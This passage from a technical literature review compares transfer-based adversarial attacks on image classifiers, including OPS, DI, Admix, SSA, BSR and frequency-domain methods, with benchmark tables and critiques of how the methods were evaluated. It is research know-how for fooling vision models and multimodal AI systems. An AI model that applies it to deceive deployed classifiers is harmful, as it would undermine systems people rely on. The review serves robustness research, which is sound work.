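Guo and colleagues state that even this lightest setting outperforms every other method they tested. Their table shows an exception on DenseNet-121, where SIA scores 99.3%, DeCoWA 98.7% and OPS 98.6%. These differences are too small to matter much, but the high scores show how little room is left for improvement on easily fooled models.

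On ViT, which is harder to fool, the attack's success rate rose from 58.7% at the default setting to 71.2% with 101 gradients per step and 76.3% with 901. It levelled off when the numbers of noise patterns and operations both reached about 20. Increasing either number helped about as much as increasing the other.

The advantage of OPS is less clear for a given amount of computation. Guo and colleagues found that DI and DEM, which averages over several differently resized copies, had higher success rates on ViT than OPS did at the same running time. They explain that most of the operations in OPS are less effective than resizing, and that a small sample of operations may not include resizing. OPS reaches a higher maximum success rate, but an attacker with little computing time may do better with plain resizing.

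The theory behind OPS only partly explains its success. Guo and colleagues argue that the victim lies near the surrogate in the space of possible classifiers, and that varying the input is a way to sample classifiers from this neighbourhood. But they measure distance by the difference in average loss, so two classifiers with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they rely on different patterns. The linear and quadratic digit models of Tramèr and colleagues were both accurate, yet they resisted each other's adversarial examples. Closeness by this measure therefore does not show that an attack will transfer.

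### Have other researchers confirmed the result?

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran OPS as a strong baseline for their own method, which shrinks the steps applied to each pixel value as the attack proceeds. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, the same budget and ten steps. The table compares their OPS results with those of Wang and colleagues, in per cent.

| Victim | Wang and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
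|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| ViT | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| PiT | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Visformer | 97.1 | 96.7 |

OPS again far outperformed the attacks it was compared with. On ViT, it reached 88.8%, compared with 65.3% for MEF and 56.0% for BSR. Adding the shrinking steps raised OPS only to 89.3%.

This is a useful check by a different research group, but it may not be fully independent. The DI results that Tao and colleagues report for the surrogate and these six victims match those of Wang and colleagues to the last digit. DI makes random choices, so separate runs would be unlikely to agree so closely. The likely explanations are shared results or the same code run with the same random seed. The OPS figures differ, which suggests a new run, though perhaps with the same software.

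It is also unclear how many gradients were used to reach the 91.2%, because Wang and colleagues refer readers to their code for each attack's settings. In their benchmark, OPS leads L2T by 27.4 points on ViT. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it led by 7.1 points with 26 gradients per step and by 24.7 with 901. The 27.4-point lead may therefore reflect the use of more gradients per step, although the different surrogate could account for some of it.

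### Five attacks with equal copies

Zhao and colleagues object to comparing an attack that averages over several copies with one that uses a single copy. They gave DI, TI (which shifts the image slightly), SI, variance tuning and Admix the same number of copies. They also removed any technique that one attack had borrowed from another, and used no momentum.

Their clearest example uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. Variance tuning with 20 copies succeeds in 68.62% of cases, compared with 65.38% for DI with one copy. When DI also uses 20 copies, its success rate rises to 76.46%. This 11-point gain from the extra copies is larger than the 8-point difference between the two methods at 20 copies. More copies helped all five attacks.

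In the main evaluation, each attack ran for 50 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate with five copies per step, or 250 gradients per image. The table shows success rates in per cent and the diversity measure discussed below.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | – |
| DI | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 0.23 |
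| TI | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 0.0017 |
| SI | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 0.00039 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 0.000091 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | −0.035 |

All five attacks beat the baseline on every network, and DI does best each time. DI also scores highest of the group against PubDef, at 85.5%, compared with 79.1% for variance tuning and 63.7% for Admix. On Google Cloud Vision, Admix scores 67% and DI 65%, but each attack was tested on only 100 images, so they differ by two images.

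Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI and TI consistently perform best, and that changing an image's geometry works better than changing its brightness, adding noise or mixing in other pictures. The result is strong for DI but weaker for TI, because variance tuning beats TI by 4.1 points on Inception-v3 and 1.4 points on ViT. These differences are small, but they at least suggest that adding noise can compete with shifting the image slightly.

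### Does diversity explain the order?

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to greater input diversity. They measured how much each method's input changes altered the surrogate's raw score for its most probable label, using 5,000 images and ten repetitions. DI had the highest value, 0.23, and Admix the lowest, −0.035. Admix therefore lowered the score on average, which they take as a sign that mixing in another picture does not preserve the label well enough.

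The diversity measure correctly predicts which methods rank first and last, but not the order of those in between. SI has about four times the diversity of variance tuning, yet variance tuning beats it on all four networks. DI has 135 times the diversity of TI but is only 2 to 7 points ahead.

The sign also makes the measure hard to interpret. If one copy raises the score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the average change is zero, although the copies differ greatly. Such cancellation could explain why SI, which darkens images to as little as a tenth of their brightness, has a lower value than TI, which shifts them by at most two pixels. If the sign of each value is ignored, Admix's is the second largest of the five, so the measure would predict that Admix transfers well.

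A more direct measure would compare the gradients from different copies, since only the gradients affect the perturbation. But more variation can't always be better, because replacing each copy with an unrelated photograph would make the gradients very diverse and useless for the attack.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, offer another explanation. They used heatmaps to show which parts of an image most influence ResNet-18. DI, SI and Admix hardly changed these areas, while BSR moved them, often to irrelevant parts of the image. Their attack enlarges separate blocks and rotates only some of them, to make the network rely on different parts of the object.

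This could explain why changing blocks separately works better than changing the whole image, but it fits poorly with the equal-copies test, where DI ranks first although it hardly shifts the surrogate's attention. BSR also does well in the Wang benchmark, even though it shifts attention to irrelevant areas.

### Why Admix and DI change places

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Admix beats DI on all 13 models in the Wang benchmark but loses to DI on all four undefended networks in the Zhao evaluation. On Inception-v3, Wang and colleagues report 67.7% for Admix and 57.1% for DI, while Zhao and colleagues report 53.4% for Admix and 69.8% for DI.

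Admix probably beats DI in large part because it uses more copies of the input. Wang and colleagues fixed the budget, step size and number of steps, but not the number of copies. If each attack kept its usual setting, DI used one copy per step and Admix several. DEM's results give some idea of how much DI could gain from more copies. DEM averages 68.1% in the same benchmark, 18.5 points more than DI and 11.5 more than Admix. But it also varies the resizing factors, so the extra copies may not account for the whole gain.

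Separating the techniques also weakens Admix more than DI. The published Admix attack combines mixing with SI's darkened copies, while Zhao and colleagues tested mixing alone. Their result shows mixing is a weak change by itself, but does not show that the complete attack is weaker than DI.

The studies also differ in the number of steps and the use of momentum, but these differences are less likely to explain the reversal. Zhao and colleagues plotted success against the number of steps, and DI and TI led throughout. When they added momentum, the ranking of the attacks stayed mostly the same. Both checks used equal numbers of copies and the reduced form of Admix, so the effect on the published version could be different.

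Each attack's settings may also matter. *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2025) argues that tests with only 10 to 30 steps underestimate what these attacks can achieve with more steps. It also reports that the best settings for Admix, BSR and two other attacks differ substantially from the official ones and significantly improve transfer. The mixing strength of 0.2 may therefore have put Admix at a disadvantage in a 50-step test. On the present evidence, DI transfers better than Admix when both use the same number of gradients, though the published Admix is stronger than DI with a single copy.

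## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Adversarial perturbations often look like grainy noise, and many researchers have believed that they are high-frequency, meaning mostly fine detail. Some defenders therefore tried to remove them by blurring or compressing images. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the early success of these defences strengthened the belief, although most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and the defences are questionable on larger datasets. The belief persists in some later work, such as *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes networks as more sensitive to high frequencies.

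### Spatial frequency and the two transforms

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while grass and narrow stripes have many high ones. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes this from "response frequency", which is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes.

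The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures how much of each cosine pattern an image contains. For a row of N pixels x₀ to x_(N−1), the coefficient of pattern k is

g[k] = λₖ · Σ xₙ · cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N)

where λ₀ = √(1/N) and every other λₖ = √(2/N). Pattern 0 is constant, pattern 1 falls once from light to dark, and higher values of k give finer patterns.

The row (10, 10, 20, 20) has the coefficients 30, −9.24, 0 and 3.83. The second coefficient, for k = 1, is calculated by multiplying the pixel values by the cosines 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924, adding the products to get −13.07, and multiplying that sum by √(2/4). The 30 reflects the average brightness. The −9.24 is negative because the row goes from dark to light, the opposite of pattern 1. Adding pattern 3, with its coefficient of 3.83, sharpens the edge in the middle, which pattern 1 alone would make too gradual.

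The energy of a row is the sum of its squared values, here 100 + 100 + 400 + 400 = 1,000. The squared coefficients have the same sum (900 + 85.4 + 0 + 14.6). The scaling factors λₖ make the two sums equal for any row, so researchers can calculate what share of a perturbation's energy lies in each band, or range of frequencies. For a whole image, the software transforms the rows and then the columns of each colour channel.

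The Fourier transform also splits an image into waves, but these waves can start at any point in their cycle:

F(u, v) = Σ Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

Here x(m, n) is the pixel value in row m and column n of an M-by-N image, and u and v set the wave's frequency down and across the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its position.

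A limit on the largest pixel change does not determine a perturbation's frequency. On a four-pixel row, the perturbations (+2, −2, +2, −2) and (+2, +2, −2, −2) both change every value by 2 and have an energy of 16. The first has 85% of its energy in the finest pattern, k = 3, while the second has the same share in the coarser pattern k = 1.

### Three questions about frequency

Researchers often run together three questions that need different experiments.

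| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Where does a perturbation's energy lie? | Subtract the original image from the adversarial example, transform the difference, and add up the squared coefficients in each band |
| Which bands is the surrogate sensitive to? | Change one band at a time, with equal energy, and count the surrogate's errors |
| Which bands carry over to other models? | Make adversarial examples on the surrogate with the perturbation confined to one band, keep the energy equal, and test them on victim models |

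An attack may put most of a perturbation's energy into high-frequency patterns that fool the surrogate, while only the small low-frequency part affects the victim model.

### Where the energy lies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every test image and averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. For an ordinary network, the perturbations' energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies, while for an adversarially trained network it was concentrated in the low frequencies, as it is in photographs.

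Yin and colleagues call the ordinary network's perturbations high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies would still have most of it outside the low frequencies, because the lower half of the frequencies in each direction of a two-dimensional DCT accounts for only a quarter of the coefficients.

Similarly, *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared two ImageNet networks and found more low-frequency energy in perturbations made on the adversarially trained one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found a similar pattern without adversarial training. They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model and attacked it with PGD on CIFAR-10. The perturbations had less high-frequency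 content than those made on an ordinary network, much like those made on a robust one. However, the classifier resisted only small perturbations well, so a low-frequency spectrum doesn't imply strong robustness.

Some of the high-frequency energy comes from taking the sign of the gradient. Maiya and colleagues note that this step moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, the gradient (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92) on a four-pixel row consists entirely of pattern 1, but its sign, (1, 1, −1, −1), has 15% of its energy in pattern 3. Measuring only the finished perturbation would therefore show fine detail that the surrogate's gradient did not contain.

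### Which bands networks are sensitive to

Yin and colleagues mapped networks' sensitivity to different frequencies by adding a single Fourier wave of fixed strength to each image, recording the error rate, and repeating this for many frequencies. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added random noise both made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but less resistant to the lowest ones.

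They also tested the networks on images with everyday kinds of damage. Noise has a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels for the damaged images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
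| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

The results for noise and fog fit the frequency explanation. The contrast result is less clear for the adversarially trained network, because it already does worse on undamaged images. Reduced contrast lowers its accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network.

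In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a normally trained network. Two kinds of image corruption can therefore have the same average strength at every frequency and still affect a network differently.

Networks can use fine detail that people barely notice. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts. They show eight images where a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original to a person. They chose these images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common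 the effect is.

Their training experiment suggests that coarse content matters more for classification. Networks trained only on low frequencies classified 61.7% to 77.1% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on where the researchers split the frequencies. Networks trained only on high frequencies classified 9.2% to 20.0% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, reached over 50% on ImageNet with high frequencies alone. They removed the low frequencies from both the training and test images, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues tested on complete photographs, which contain strong coarse patterns that their high-frequency networks had never seen.

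Making a network less sensitive to fine detail does little to protect it. Wang, Wu and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of an ordinary network, which weakens its response to high frequencies. Its accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

### Does the dataset decide?

Maiya and colleagues argue that the important frequencies depend on the dataset. They computed the gradient of a network's highest score with respect to the perturbation and transformed it with the DCT. For ordinary networks, the gradient was concentrated in high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but in low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training shifted the CIFAR-10 gradient towards low frequencies, but on the other two datasets it only made the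 existing pattern more concentrated.

The results of single-frequency attacks matched the pattern in the gradients. Maiya and colleagues kept one DCT frequency of the gradient at a time and used its sign as the attack step. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked better against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, adversarial training did not reverse which of the two worked better. This difference between the datasets also held for a VGG-16 network. It remained when the researchers shrank the ImageNet photographs, so image size alone does not seem to explain it.

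These experiments mainly measure sensitivity. Maiya and colleagues also treat the gradient's spectrum as the perturbation's spectrum, but the four-pixel example shows that the two are not proportional when the attack uses only the signs of the gradient.

Yin's ImageNet map is compatible with Maiya's findings, even though it shows an ordinary network that is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, or waves with up to 31 cycles across the image, while a 224-pixel image can hold waves with up to 112. Most of the frequencies on the map are therefore low relative to the image's full range.

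The dataset is unlikely to be the only influence. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied the Fourier transform to networks' input gradients and found that sensitivity to each frequency depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient and found clear differences between ImageNet networks. They used these differences to design an attack that edits the image's spectrum.

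### CNNs and vision transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* that architecture matters. They made PGD examples on each network with a budget of 8/255, removed their high frequencies, and gradually restored them. They did the same with unaltered images and compared each network's accuracy on the two sets.

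For CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on the two sets when only low frequencies remained. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial examples rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For three transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin), accuracy on the two sets already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that middle and high frequencies account for most of the accuracy loss in CNNs, and low and middle frequencies for most of it in transformers. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, although Maiya's TinyImageNet results for CNNs point to lower frequencies.

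Removing high frequencies also blurs the image, which complicates the comparison. If a CNN can't recognise a heavily blurred photograph, a perturbation can't lower its accuracy much, whatever frequencies the perturbation contains. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test on ResNet-18 by combining low frequencies from the adversarial example with high frequencies from the original. The same test on transformers would show whether the difference between architectures is real.

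Confining the attack to one frequency band avoids the blurring. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports such a test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With a budget of 8/255 and 400 samples, low-frequency PGD succeeded in 79% of cases and high-frequency PGD in 82%. The difference is within sampling error, so these models were about equally vulnerable in both bands. However, they are not ordinary classifiers, and the test did not measure transfer.

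### Which bands carry over

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) found that an attacker who searches only among low-frequency patterns can still find perturbations close to the smallest possible. This could be because low frequencies are effective, or because the attacker has fewer values to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, distinguished between these explanations and tested transfer.

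They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. At each step, they took the DCT of the perturbation, set some coefficients to zero, and inverted the transform before computing the gradient. They kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, always with the same number of coefficients. In the main comparison, they kept 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 coefficients, or 18.3%.

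The low-frequency search worked best of the four. All four searched over the same number of coefficients, so a smaller search space cannot explain the result. Low-frequency perturbations also transferred much better than unrestricted ones to an adversarially trained network, and four defences that process the image before classification added almost no protection against them. But restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between undefended networks or make targeted attacks transfer to defended ones.

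Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had mainly made the networks less vulnerable to perturbations outside the low frequencies. An attacker has no reason to avoid the other bands when targeting undefended networks, since these share weaknesses there too. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because equal limits on the largest pixel change don't guarantee equal energy in each band.

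The advantage of low frequencies disappeared on CIFAR-10. When both the source and target networks were adversarially trained, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time with no frequency restriction, but only 20.0% when the attacker kept just the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies. Examples made on an ordinary network succeeded against the same target about 14% of the time at every setting. The target already mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered images, so the attacks from the ordinary network barely worked and provide little evidence about frequency.

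Low-frequency perturbations also have the practical drawback that they can be visible. At 16/255, people could see those confined to the lowest 128 by 128 frequencies or fewer, although the objects remained recognisable.

Sharma's networks were all CNNs, so the experiment doesn't show which frequency bands transfer from a CNN to a transformer. If Chen's results hold on ImageNet, perturbations made on a CNN would tend to have finer patterns than those that fool a transformer. This could help explain why MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 rarely fool ViT in the Wang benchmark. It would also fit Springer's finding that adversarially trained surrogates are much better at fooling ViT, since perturbations made on such networks contain more low-frequency energy. Both results have other possible explanations, including differences in the networks' features. To test the frequency explanation, an experimenter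 could repeat Sharma's attack with CNNs and transformers as both surrogates and victims, keeping the energy equal in every band. If the explanation is correct, restricting a CNN surrogate to low frequencies should improve transfer to transformers but not to other ordinary CNNs.

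## How do frequency-domain attacks work, and do they transfer better?

Some frequency attacks filter the gradient to make the perturbation coarser, and others create copies of the input by randomly changing its frequencies. In the Wang benchmark, the best of them average a success rate of just under 69%, far better than plain MI-FGSM but worse than several attacks that work directly on pixels, such as BSR and OPS.

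### Blurring the gradient

Translation invariance, or TI, began as an input change. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises the image over a set of shifted copies, which amounts to a weighted average of their gradients:

ḡ = Σ wᵢⱼ · ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢⱼ(x′ₜ)), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i rows and j columns, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that shift. Computing a gradient for every shift is slow, so the attacker assumes that the surrogate's gradient stays the same when the image moves by a few pixels. Each term is then the same gradient shifted back by i rows and j columns, and adding the terms up blurs it:

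ḡ ≈ W ∗ ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y)

W is the grid of weights, and ∗ replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This takes only one gradient per step.

A blur is a low-pass filter, which means it keeps coarse patterns and weakens fine ones. Suppose a blur replaces each value in a four-pixel row with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, repeating the end values where neighbours are missing. This multiplies the row's four DCT coefficients, from coarsest to finest, by 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15.

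The blur works as a filter and doesn't reproduce the effect of shifting the image. If a classifier were completely unaffected by shifts, every shifted copy would have the same loss as the original, and averaging would return the plain gradient, not a blurred one. This difference between blurring and shifting may help explain why TI did well in the Zhao evaluation, which used shifted copies, but hardly improves on MI-FGSM (38.8% against 38.3%) in the Wang benchmark, which uses the blur.

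The averages differ only slightly, but the blur changes success rates a lot on some victims. It lowers success on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0% and on PiT from 22.5% to 16.5%. Against DiffPure, it raises success from 13.3% to 32.3%, probably because DiffPure's noise removal also removes fine patterns but leaves coarse ones. The blur also raises success against HGD and randomised smoothing, but it makes little difference against the adversarially trained classifier and slightly lowers success against NRP. The original paper's main result, an average of 82% against eight defences, came from combining TI with DI and four surrogates.

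Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, found a similar trade-off in a more controlled comparison. They used a wavelet transform, another reversible way to separate coarse content from fine detail, to split the original image into a coarse part x_l and the remainder x_h. At a randomly chosen layer k of the surrogate, they mixed three sets of features:

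α · f_k(x_l) + β · f_k(x_h) + γ · f_k(z), with random weights that add up to 1

Using the whole adversarial example as z worked better against undefended networks, while using only its coarse part worked better against adversarially trained ones. When the whole example was used for the first t of ten steps and the coarse part for the rest, increasing t raised success on the undefended networks and lowered it on the adversarially trained ones.

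The complete attack, CMF, uses both versions. At each step, it makes N trial updates with the coarse part, then uses the whole-example version to average the gradients of the N resulting images. It updates the adversarial example with gradients from both stages, which requires about 2N gradients per step. CMF averages 60.7% on the Wang benchmark.

### The spectrum simulation attack

Long and colleagues use the DCT to make input copies. Their spectrum simulation attack, SSA, appears as SSM in the Wang benchmark. To make one copy, the attacker:

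1. adds Gaussian noise ξ to the image, with a standard deviation of 16, the same as the budget
2. applies the DCT to the whole image, one colour channel at a time
3. multiplies each coefficient by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5
4. inverts the DCT to get an image again.

In symbols, this is

T(x) = IDCT(DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M)

where IDCT is the inverse transform, M is the table of random factors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attacker makes 20 copies per step, computes the gradient for each with respect to the current adversarial example, and uses the average. A ten-step attack therefore takes 200 gradients per image.

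The row (10, 10, 20, 20) from the previous section has the coefficients 30, −9.24, 0 and 3.83. Multiplying them by random factors of 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 gives 30, −13.86, 0 and 1.91. Inverting the DCT then gives a row of about (6.5, 10.0, 20.0, 23.5). The average brightness stays the same, but the row now changes more gradually from dark to light.

Long and colleagues justify SSA with spectrum saliency maps, their name for the gradients with respect to an image's DCT coefficients. Averaged over all images, the map for SSA's copies covered almost all the frequencies in the maps of several other networks, while the maps for SI's and Admix's copies covered fewer. They conclude that SSA imitates a wider range of victim models.

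This is only indirect evidence, because the maps were compared by eye. The mathematical proof shows that SSA changes the surrogate's map, as nearly any change to the image would, but not that the new map is closer to the victim's.

With momentum and an Inception-v3 surrogate, SSA had an average success rate of 83.9% on five other undefended networks, compared with 45.4% for MI-FGSM. Long and colleagues also report an average of 95.4% against nine defences, but that attack combined SSA with SI, TI, DI and momentum and used four surrogates. With the same surrogates but without SI, the combination averaged 92.2%, compared with 89.8% when Admix replaced SSA.

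### What does the DCT add?

The DCT is linear and reversible, so an attacker could achieve any change to the coefficients by changing the pixels directly. In the example above, they could have subtracted 3.5 from the first pixel and added 3.5 to the last. The noise doesn't depend on the DCT either, because independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution before and after the transform.

The DCT does affect which random changes are likely. Suppose the attacker multiplies either the four pixels or the four coefficients by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. In both cases, the change has on average one twelfth of the row's energy, or about 83 out of 1,000. Scaling the pixels spreads this energy evenly over the four patterns on average, while scaling the coefficients puts 90% of it into the average-brightness pattern, because that pattern's coefficient holds 90% of the row's energy.

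Photographs have most of their energy in coarse patterns, so scaling a photograph's frequency coefficients mainly changes brightness and shading, whereas scaling its pixels adds grain. For example, if a colour channel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, its constant pattern holds 80% of the energy, and SSA can shift the whole channel up or down by as much as 60. SSA shifts red, green and blue by different amounts, which changes the photograph's colours. This fits Long and colleagues' sample copies, in which the colours change but the objects remain recognisable.

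Long and colleagues tested whether the DCT helps by removing it and applying the random factors directly to pixels. Without it, average success on six undefended networks, including the surrogate, fell for all four surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the drop was 15.0 points. If both versions used the same number of copies, as the design implies, the number of copies cannot explain the difference.

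However, leaving out the DCT also replaced coarse changes with grain, so the test does not show that an attacker has to work in the frequency domain. The range of the random factors may also have favoured SSA. Long and colleagues chose 0.5 to 1.5 because SSA transferred best with it, but a narrower range might suit the pixel version.

Another of their tests suggests that transfer depends on how much of the image each random change affects. They applied the DCT to separate blocks of the image, from 8 by 8 pixels up to the full 299 by 299, and transfer was best with the full image. The transform was the same at every block size, but each random factor changes only the block it is applied to, so a larger block lets each factor change more of the image.

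A researcher could test this explanation by adding smooth random changes directly to the pixels, using the same average strength at each frequency, the same noise and the same number of copies as SSA. If this attack transferred as well as SSA, the DCT would be only a convenient way to produce the changes.

### Do equal numbers of copies remove the advantage?

The number of copies accounts for some of SSA's reported lead. Without momentum, SSA with 20 copies fooled Inception-v4 65.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for DI with one copy. In Zhao's equal-copies experiment, increasing DI's copies from one to 20 raised its success by 11 points, so the extra copies could account for much of SSA's 17-point lead. Long and colleagues found that SSA itself did worst with one copy, improving quickly up to 20 copies and slowly after that.

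SSA still outperforms variance tuning, which adds only noise, when both use 20 samples per step. With momentum and the Inception-v3 surrogate, variance tuning had an average success rate of 67.5% on the five other networks, 16.4 points lower than SSA. SSA takes somewhat longer for the same number of gradients because it also computes the DCT and its inverse, which took about 0.6 of the 1.9 seconds per image on Inception-v3.

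Moving parts of the image around seems to work better than scaling its frequencies. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested SSA and BSR, with 20 copies each, on eight defended models. The table shows average success rates in per cent, including those of their own attack, which is described below.

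| Surrogate | SSA | BSR | Zheng and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 34.1 | 44.5 | 68.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 64.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.5 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

BSR beat SSA with every surrogate. With Inception-v4, even Admix beat SSA, by 44.2% to 40.0%, although it used only 15 copies.

The new attack, the Frequency-Space Attack, scored highest with all four surrogates. It makes each copy by adding noise to the image's Fourier transform, multiplying the result by random factors, and inverting the transform. It then repeatedly blurs and shrinks the gradient, enlarges the results to the original size, and sums them, giving the blurrier ones more weight.

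Zheng and colleagues attribute part of its success to stronger noise at high frequencies, but unless their code differs from their formula, the attack does not produce such noise. The formula multiplies the noise by a weight that depends on pixel position before applying the Fourier transform. This makes the noise stronger towards the bottom right of the image but leaves its energy spread evenly over all frequencies on average.

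The gradient blur is a more likely reason for some of the gain, since TI's blur also helps against several defences. Giving BSR the same blur would make the comparison fairer. The lead over BSR also depends heavily on the surrogate. The average lead of 23.6 points reported in the abstract is for Inception-v3 alone, and the average over all four surrogates is 13.7 points.

### Neighbours and mixed frequencies

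The table shows average success rates (%) from the Wang benchmark for frequency and pixel-based attacks. It includes the frequency attacks above and two more, FGSRA and MFI (mixed-frequency input). "Undefended" is the average over the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate, and "defended" is the average over the five defences.

| Attack | Main change | Overall | Undefended | Defended |
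|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| **Frequency-based** | | | | |
| TI | Blurred gradient | 38.8 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| CMF | Mixed coarse and fine features | 60.7 | 62.7 | 50.3 |
| MFI | Fine detail from other images | 67.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| SSA | Randomly scaled frequencies | 68.7 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| FGSRA | Neighbours in frequency | 68.8 | 75.8 | 53.0 |
| **Pixel-based** | | | | |
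| VMI-FGSM | Noise | 52.7 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| Admix | Another picture mixed in | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| GRA | Neighbours in pixel values | 67.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 |
| DEM | Several sizes | 68.1 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| BSR | Blocks shuffled and rotated | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |

FGSRA and GRA are fairly similar, since both combine gradients from images near the current one. FGSRA does about four points better than GRA on undefended networks and nearly four points worse on defended ones. Choosing neighbours by frequency may therefore have more effect on which networks the attack fools than on how many it fools, though other differences between the two attacks could also contribute.

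MFI and Admix both mix in content from other images, but MFI's average success rate is 11 points higher. Its lead is largest against DiffPure, where it succeeds 46.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for Admix. This may be because the borrowed detail differs from copy to copy and disrupts fine adversarial patterns. The attack would then rely more on coarse patterns, which are more likely to survive DiffPure. However, the two attacks may also have used different numbers of copies.

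More recent work continues to combine frequency bands. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proposes Self-Mix, which rotates an image's frequency representation to disturb both coarse content and fine texture. Outside image classification, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a DCT-based objective and frequency-based gradient regularisation each improved transfer to commercial models that process images and text.

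### When the two gradients are the same

*Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, by Jin and colleagues, presents another attack called FSA, which combines gradients from the spatial and frequency domains. It computes one gradient with respect to the pixels and another with respect to the DCT coefficients, then converts the second back to pixels. It first updates the pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, then computes a new gradient and updates the remaining pixels.

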